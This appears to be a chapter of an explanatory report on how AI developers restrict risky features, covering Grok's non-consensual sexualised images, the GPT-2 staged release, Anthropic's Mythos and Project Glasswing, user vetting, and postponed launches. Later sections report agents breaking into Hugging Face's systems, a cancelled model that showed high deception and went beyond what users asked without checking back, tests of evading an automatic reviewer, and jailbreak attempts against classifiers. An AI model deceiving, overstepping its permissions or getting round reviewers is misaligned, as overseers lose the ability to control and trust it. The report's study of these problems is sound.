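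X restricted the feature in two steps. On 8 January 2026 it limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it said it had stopped the account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing "such as bikinis", even for paying users. It also said it would block all users from making such images in places where they are illegal, according to The Jakarta Post's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X says it will sort of crack down* pointed out that the rules differed between the public account and the Grok tab on X, and Conger and colleagues found that the limits didn't extend to Grok's separate app and website.

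Meanwhile, Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. The Philippines followed on 16 January, after X had announced its second set of limits. All three countries had lifted their blocks by early February.

Nine Reuters reporters tested the limits almost at once. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. That drop, from 82% to 67%, could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have produced it. They also found that Grok's public account was no longer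 producing sexualised images in the same large numbers as before.

To measure how much public abuse remained, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March and examined some 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. A model flagged likely cases and a person checked them. In 1,526 conversations, about 3%, a user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok supplied one. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The January counts used looser definitions, which explains part of the gap between 3% and the earlier shares of 41% to 65%. Taken with Reuters' observation, though, the study suggests that the limits greatly reduced public abuse. It didn't cover private use of the app, where Reuters had found that Grok readily complied.

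The remaining cases also show a weakness in banning particular garments. Only about 5% involved a request for swimwear, while 60% involved making existing clothes more revealing. Conger and colleagues had already noticed that Grok refused requests for bikinis but supplied leotards. A user can reach a sexualised picture through several small edits, each of which might be acceptable by itself, so a filter that checks one request at a time will miss some of these pictures.

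Critics argue that xAI could have foreseen this. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X filed under EU law assessed Grok, and cited reporting that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI's best defence is that sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries and that a broad filter would also block fashion shoots and holiday photographs. But its rivals' refusals show that a developer can reject requests like those from Reuters' reporters and still offer image generation.

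International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the deepfakes were still on the platform. In July the British MP Jess Asato sued xAI over fake sexual images of her, asking the court to order permanent technical safeguards, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January. The investigation was still open at Ofcom's October update, though by then Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December.

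### Charging for a harmful feature

X said that limiting image creation to subscribers added "an extra layer of protection" because the company could hold abusers to account, according to Editorji's *X implements tech measures to prevent Grok from generating sexualised AI content* (2026). The argument has some force because a payment usually leaves a name and a card number, a banned subscriber loses money, and the volume of images fell after 8 January.

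The paywall limits who may use the feature, but a safety restriction should also separate dangerous users from harmless ones, and willingness to pay is a poor way to do that. OpenAI and Anthropic vet the people who apply for their hacking models and ask what they need them for, whereas X charged a subscription fee. Someone determined to humiliate an ex-partner may be more willing to pay than someone who wants a harmless image, and the payment does nothing to protect the person in the photograph. An audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, concluded that the paywall made money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk.

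X's argument could still hold if the company used what it knew about its subscribers to hold them accountable. Fontana and colleagues found that 839 users were behind the 1,526 cases, and that the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X kept image creation behind the paywall, as it said it would in January, these were paying customers whose requests were visible to anyone. Suspending a few accounts early could have prevented a noticeable share of the abuse. The study doesn't show how many accounts X suspended, but repeat requesters contributed to the abuse throughout the five weeks, which suggests that enforcement wasn't prompt.

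X's second step also suggests that the fee was not enough. Within a week, the company had applied its ban on revealing edits to paying subscribers too, which would have been unnecessary if payment had kept abusers out. The paywall reduced abuse by reducing the number of users, just as it would have reduced use of any other feature. Alongside a ban on the harmful edits and real enforcement against subscribers, it could play a modest part in protecting people.

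### Consent checks and other narrower limits

Blocking all images of people, as Google did, stops abuse without requiring the developer to judge individual requests, but it also blocks harmless uses such as family portraits and school history projects. Developers have several narrower options, and how well they work depends on the kind of harm.

To appear in videos on OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, users first made a short recording of their face and voice, which OpenAI used to check their identity and capture their likeness. They then chose who could use that likeness, and could withdraw permission or remove any video that included it. Sora blocked videos of living public figures who hadn't opted in. This system let OpenAI check for consent, whereas Grok had relied on whatever the user typed.

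Consent checks have gaps. Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, said it got past Sora's identity check within a day of launch by using fake footage of well-known people. Dead people can't record themselves to give consent, and OpenAI initially allowed videos of historical figures. In October 2025 it paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. To give consent, people also have to hand over a recording of their face and voice, which is itself sensitive data.

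Watermarks work best against deception, if the audience can see or check them. They would have done very little for Grok's victims, because the pictures came from Grok's own account and viewers already knew they were fake. Someone hearing a cloned voice on the phone has no easy way to check for a watermark.

Blocking a list of famous names protects only the people on the list. Fontana and colleagues classified almost a quarter of Grok's targets as private individuals, though they warn that their model was often wrong about who was a public figure. Blocking pictures of children protects the most vulnerable people and restricts legitimate users fairly little, but it depends on guessing ages from photographs, and it does not protect the adult women who made up most of Grok's targets.

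Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. Before selling a system in the EU, providers must build in adequate technical safeguards, such as measures to detect abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A developer can meet that standard by refusing to sexualise any photograph of a real person, which avoids having to verify consent for each picture. This would also block the few users who want such pictures of themselves, but that is a much smaller loss than Google's six months without images of people. Enforcement is less certain, because the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools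 takes effect*, 2026).

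## Staged release and access for selected users

When Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate images of people, teachers and other legitimate users lost the feature along with anyone who wanted to abuse it. A staged release reduces that loss by lifting the limit over time, and tiered access does so by lifting it only for some users. A defender-first window combines the two by giving selected defenders the capability early, so that they can repair weaknesses before more people have it.

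A staged release justifies its delay only if someone does something useful with the time, and tiered access works only if the developer can tell whom to trust. Giving defenders access before the wider release has to meet both conditions.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The model could continue almost any opening with a page or so of coherent prose, though it often needed a few tries. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version with less than a tenth as many parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI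 later released three larger versions.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the public version |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with selected researchers before the public had them, so this early staged release included some tiered access. When it decided on the May release, the company considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help the model needed, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would probably build something similar. It also looked for signs of misuse.

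Researchers at Cornell University found that readers believed GPT-2's news stories almost as often as real ones. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for New York Times articles, OpenAI reported in August. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. In a later Cornell test, text from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final gain as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremist groups could do the same.

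OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, well short of the 99.9% accuracy or more that the company thought a working system would need. If one article in a hundred were machine-written, and a detector were wrong about 5% of both machine-written and human-written articles, then out of 10,000 articles it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

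When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak reassurance about the full model, because the company had publicly released only smaller versions until then. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience in language modelling, then made their own 1.5-billion-parameter version using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They published it while OpenAI was still holding back the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, which it wasn't, and that releasing their version would help people counter machine-written text.

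In February, OpenAI had written that other researchers could reproduce its GPT-2 results. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. That discussion took place, and the AI company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar staged releases for their own models. By November, however, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it was continuing with its plan so that others could study a complete staged release, which suggests that the last stage offered little protection by then.

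A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service and planned to publish the model's parameters later. The parameters leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it didn't plan to make it generally available. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. In a few weeks the company had used it to find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Besides the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined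 several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of most servers' software, to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of these flaws, and written many exploits (working attacks that use a flaw), without human guidance.

Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread before long, including to people who wouldn't use them safely, so it set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The 12 founding organisations included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output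 tokens.

Anthropic said that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

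Repairs to open-source software went far more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the company's public counts in May. In November, Anthropic (2026) published newer counts that cover flaws found by all its Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
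| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled. The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and some reports are mistaken. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. By May, several maintainers had already told the company that they were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

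Giving defenders access to a model first protects people only when repairs reach their machines. Mozilla could make its browser safer quickly because it was fixing its own code. A volunteer maintainer who receives 30 reports at once may need months to fix them, and users then have to install the update. When flaws are found faster than anyone can repair them, the unrepaired ones accumulate, and someone using the next capable model could rediscover them.

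Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, inviting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was how many people a major attack on an organisation could affect, which the company estimated at more than 100 million for most partners. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The expansion would give access to about 200 organisations in total, at most about one in a thousand of those that Anthropic thought would need it.

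### One model sold as two products

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its existing Glasswing partners. The company says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Outsiders can't inspect the parameters to confirm this, but test results for later versions fit the claim. On a set of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page attributes to Fable's safeguards.

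Selling one model in two forms leaves almost all of the protection to the classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, but the tests didn't include attempts to get around them. The company also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on many different requests, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and said it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them widely. To help with this, it began storing all traffic to both models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

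The split also let Anthropic trust users in one subject but not another. It planned to give selected biologists a version of the model without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the hacking blocks. A researcher designing gene therapies doesn't need exploits, and keeping the hacking blocks limits what someone could do with a stolen account.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 through a scanning tool, without direct access to the model. The tool returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Customers can't ask it for an exploit because there is nowhere to type the request. Someone could still scan a copy of another company's code to find its weaknesses, but would have to write the attack some other way.

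### How OpenAI and Anthropic vet users

OpenAI had started vetting users two months before Glasswing. It launched its scheme on 5 February 2026 alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Unverified users could still use GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI sent their traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2 when a monitor flagged it as a high hacking risk, according to the company's *Cyber Safety*. According to a daily.dev summary, individuals could reduce this rerouting by proving their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers doing more advanced work needed an invitation.

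In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained for defensive work. It refused fewer security requests and could reverse-engineer compiled programs, which means working out what they do without their source code. Analysts need this to examine malware, because the criminals who write it don't publish the source code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the first users to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. But OpenAI planned to extend the wider scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

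Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic moved in the same direction. Its verification scheme had covered its less capable models since the spring, and it added Mythos in October. The scheme now has three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

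| Scheme | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, basic trusted access | Individuals and teams | Government photo ID for individuals | Fewer blocks on security work |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Verified users who seek a higher tier | Further evidence of being a defender | Fewer refusals, analysis of compiled software |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, description of the work | Malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
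| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, staff background checks | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Test attacks on systems such as power grids |

Verifying an applicant's identity doesn't show what they intend to do. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This is reasonable evidence of purpose, but it still relies on the applicant's word. Applicants for the lower tiers mostly describe their own work, so the developer has to check their purpose afterwards by monitoring their activity. This explains why both companies are wary of customers whose activity they can't see. Anthropic requires most members to let it store their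 data, and OpenAI warned that it might limit its more permissive models where it keeps no records, according to Botcrawl.

Approved users still face limits. OpenAI blocks verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. Anthropic forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes.

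A user's purpose is harder to check in biology than in cybersecurity, because a company can authorise an attack on its own network but no owner can authorise the redesign of a virus. OpenAI has a separate trust-based scheme for GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model, and Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists. A developer can check that an applicant works at a real laboratory and study how they use the model, but it still relies heavily on the laboratory's own supervision.

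### Is "too dangerous to release" a sales pitch?

Critics have suspected since GPT-2 that developers use talk of danger as advertising. In February 2019 the digital-rights group EFF objected to OpenAI "hinting about dangers without backing them up", but left open whether the company was right to withhold the model. When OpenAI released the full version later that year, the technology site The Next Web mocked the earlier alarm with the headline "Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?" OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. Its partners produced some of the evidence EFF wanted, but only after the company had made its claim.

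Anthropic had more to gain from publicity. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the company announced the expansion of Glasswing a day after disclosing its plan to go public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, referred to "months of headlines that teased" the model. In June the security firm VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had claimed thousands of serious flaws, but its first report named only one entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The company's ledger then showed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had referred to 88 published advisories.

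The timing of the June release also invites suspicion. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and called its safeguards "robust enough". Anthropic may have made them strong enough in that week by giving up precision, which would reconcile the two statements. It had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5 launched with blocks that covered most of biology and chemistry. Even so, a reader of the first statement wouldn't have expected a release a week later.

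Anthropic responds to the complaint about missing evidence by saying that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Instead, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Once the details are released, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the description. A hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, but the CVE list and the software's maintainers can help establish that. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, which answers much of VulnCheck's original objection.

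Outside testers also found the model unusually capable. Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and the security company XBOW called it a "significant step up over all existing models" at attacking websites. Some of the early headlines came from a draft announcement that leaked through human error, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. So the danger was real, and the strongest version of the marketing charge, that Anthropic invented it, is wrong. The warning could still have served as advertising, and this evidence doesn't show how much the prospect of publicity influenced how Anthropic presented the model.

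### Was the real problem a shortage of computing power?

Another suspicion is that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it couldn't serve the model to everyone. The prices give this some support. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 per million tokens, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, so Anthropic released a model of this class to the public only when it could sell one for less than half the price. The company also admitted in June that its capacity was limited, when it included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks at first.

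But a shortage doesn't explain the form of the restriction. A company short of computing power can raise prices, set usage caps or open a waiting list. It doesn't need to investigate its customers, and blocking hacking requests would save little computing power while people could still run enormous programming jobs. Fable 5 was limited on subscriptions but fully available through the API from its first day, and its cyber blocks applied there too. Anthropic also named capacity as the reason for the subscription limits, so it didn't present every capacity limit as a safety measure.

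Limited computing power may still have affected the timing. A company that can't meet demand loses less revenue by waiting, so waiting would have cost Anthropic less in April than it would have cost a rival with spare capacity. The $100 million in credits is also hard to count as a sacrifice, because Anthropic valued them at its own prices and the computing probably cost it less.

### Do selected partners get an unfair lead?

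The objection about favoured partners is the hardest to answer, because giving defenders access first creates an advantage on purpose. Three of Glasswing's founding members, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and they could use Mythos Preview months before smaller competitors could apply for it. Willison (2026), an independent developer, was sceptical of OpenAI's promise to "democratize access", noting that people who wanted its best security tools still had to fill in another application form after proving their identity. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, Willison thought the danger might justify a huge effort to get ahead of attackers, but called the closed release "bad news for those of us who are not trusted partners".

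OpenAI could also be accused of inconsistency. A TechCrunch headline from 30 April said the company had restricted its Cyber model after "dissing" Anthropic for limiting Mythos (quoted in AppSec Santa, 2026). However, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users since its launch on 14 April, so the two companies had differed mainly in how many people they gave access to.

Anthropic says in its defence that it chose Glasswing partners by how many people depend on their software. A repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects far more people than a repair by a small firm. This justifies giving partners early access to the model to repair their own systems, but it justifies letting a security vendor use the model to improve its products only if the improvements reach the public sooner than they otherwise would. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained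 over five times the usual number of patches, so that company's customers may have benefited in this way.

The October scheme reduced the advantage by letting any qualifying company apply, but some of it may persist. A security firm applying for Red Team Access can cite a recent credit in the CVE list for discovering a flaw. Firms that had Mythos Preview in April found such flaws more easily. A small firm without this or another recognised credential needs at least one year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These are sensible checks on unfamiliar applicants, but established companies can pass them more easily.

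### A volunteer without an organisation

An unpaid developer who maintains a file-compression library in the evenings might belong to no approved organisation, even if millions of programs include her library. A head start is supposed to help defenders like her, and she would have less time than anyone at Apple to fix the flaws the model finds.

In April 2026 she couldn't have joined Glasswing as a founding partner. She could have applied for help through Anthropic's programme for open-source maintainers, but she might not have been given Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had scanned her library, it would have sent her reports of flaws, possibly more than she could handle. OpenAI's basic scheme was easier to enter. A photograph of her ID was enough to reduce the blocks on its ordinary models, though the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber required further vetting.

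Her position improved in October. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to individuals and explicitly includes open-source maintainers. She needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of her security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days but can move faster. AppSec Santa's author described being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon under the earlier version of the scheme. Once approved, she can use Mythos to confirm that a reported flaw is real and work on a patch. She can't get the tier for developing exploits, which is only for organisations. That limit seems reasonable for most maintenance, although a working exploit is sometimes the clearest proof that a repair is urgent.

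Cost remains a problem because Anthropic charges separately for each use of Mythos 5.1 on its cheapest paid plan, so she would be paying to protect companies that use her library for free. The $35 million in credits Anthropic announced in August is for organisations that help maintainers, so she would benefit only if one of those organisations chose her project.

Some maintainers can't qualify. A person who contributes under a pseudonym may be unwilling to hand over a passport. Anthropic also considers the legal environment in which an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force them to share their access, which could exclude a volunteer because of where she lives. The company has good reason to be careful, since an attacker could join a project to plant a flaw in it, and a record of useful contributions doesn't rule that out. Anthropic could still run the scan itself for a maintainer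 it can't verify and send her a tested patch with each report.

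## Postponed and cancelled launches

Unlike tiered access, a postponement keeps everyone outside the company waiting, so its value depends on what the developer does in the meantime. The best way to judge a postponement is by its release condition, meaning what has to happen before the launch.

A developer that postpones a launch may give a new date, name a test that the product has to pass, or set no condition at all. If it gives only a date, the launch can go ahead on that day whether or not anything has improved. No result could show that a delay had succeeded or failed if the developer set no condition. Naming a test commits the developer to a specific safety concern. If the developer describes the test beforehand and publishes the result, outsiders can later ask whether the product passed and whether the test measured the right thing. Announcements often combine these approaches, and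 some developers change the condition during the delay.

### GPT-6 Astra and the August slowdown

OpenAI was already holding back some training when it slowed work on Astra because of Astra's hacking ability. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. It used the time to isolate its training systems, tighten network controls and expand monitoring. OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the danger came from its own training and testing, and delaying a launch would not have reduced it.

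In August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, Axios reported. Under its safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, the company had to slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place. A model counts as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

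The further tests made Astra look more dangerous. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and it released the model two days later.

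The framework helps explain this sequence, because it bases the required strength of safeguards on a model's abilities and makes release depend on those safeguards. OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with access for more defenders to follow.

Outsiders could check part of this condition. The definition of critical ability was public and OpenAI described its evidence, but OpenAI didn't say how well the safeguards had to perform, so readers can't tell whether Astra would still have qualified if it had refused fewer requests in the jailbreak tests.

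It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the delay. OpenAI compared Astra with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributed Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so some of the gains probably predated August. A comparison of Astra before and after the slowdown would have been more informative. The changes to the training environment are easier to attribute to the pause, because OpenAI linked the two. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until new security requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when Astra came out.

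### Did OpenAI delay GPT-6.1 Astra or drop it?

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

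These faults matter more in a model that works alone for long periods. Gangwar reported that people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve most at handling tasks without human help. Someone who gives an agent a day's work relies on its report of what it did, so if the agent exceeds its permissions and then misdescribes its actions, the user loses their main way of catching the problem.

OpenAI's explanation suggests a relative standard, because Jain compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations. GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard in the company's own tests. It never went after the decoys in the hacking test. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action during an office task, and the model could stop, look for a safer method, retry a similar command or exploit a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. Requiring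 each model to behave at least as well as the last is a sensible minimum for a company that releases models every few weeks, but it doesn't show that the earlier model was safe enough.

OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, though some headlines called the model "shelved", which could suggest that it might come back. On 26 October, OpenAI published safety tests for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The shared version number doesn't establish that Terra was the cancelled model under another name. For customers waiting for a better Astra, the cancellation amounted to a delay. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than an October launch would have been.

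The clearest announced change in GPT-6.2 Astra was stricter cyber safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that these might get in the way of some vulnerability research and security testing. Such safeguards reduce misuse by customers but don't make a model more honest about its own work. The OpenAI system card for GPT-6.2 includes a test called "Blocker Deception", so the company was examining deception before this launch, but the test's inclusion doesn't show that the fault was fixed. A comparison of GPT-6.2, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the two evaluations that stopped the October launch would settle whether it was.

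Such a comparison also needs the tests to stay the same. On 22 September, six days before the cancellation became public, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations. It added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. This is good practice, since without those results a later model could appear better or worse only because the questions had changed.

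### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced his company's delay on 30 November in an essay about slowing AI development. News reports differed on whether Anthropic had delayed a model's training or its release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was pausing the release of its latest model.

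Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a passage by Amodei reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic did this mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

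The confusion is understandable because the essay also described a pause in releases, in a passage Johnson quoted. Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for those models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model. These delays have different conditions.

| What Anthropic put off | What it is waiting for |
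|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | January, or later if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory |
| General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment |

The wait for better classifiers is the most useful of these conditions for outsiders, since Anthropic could publish how often the old and new classifiers stop a jailbreak and how often they block legitimate work. The pretraining delay has a date, which Anthropic has promised to extend if it is "not satisfied". That is better than a date alone, but the company hasn't published a measure of satisfaction. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports the 14-day wait, which depends only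 on time. The wait gives staff a chance to notice a fault before the model can pass it on to its successors, though a subtle fault may take longer to find.

Delaying pretraining has an advantage over delaying a release, because someone can steal an unreleased model, employees can use it, and it can misbehave inside the company. If Anthropic strengthens its security before pretraining, it never has to rely on the weaker defences to protect the new model. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the company has to choose its safeguards based on what it knows about earlier models.

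This case is also unusual because it did not follow an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused training over the summer after their agents got out of control. Some people in the industry credited those pauses to an open letter, signed by Amodei and others, on building the means to slow frontier AI if necessary. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, welcomed the pauses but wanted companies next time to act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". The November delay was proactive in this sense. No firm rule seems to have required the delay, either. In February 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic rolled back an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

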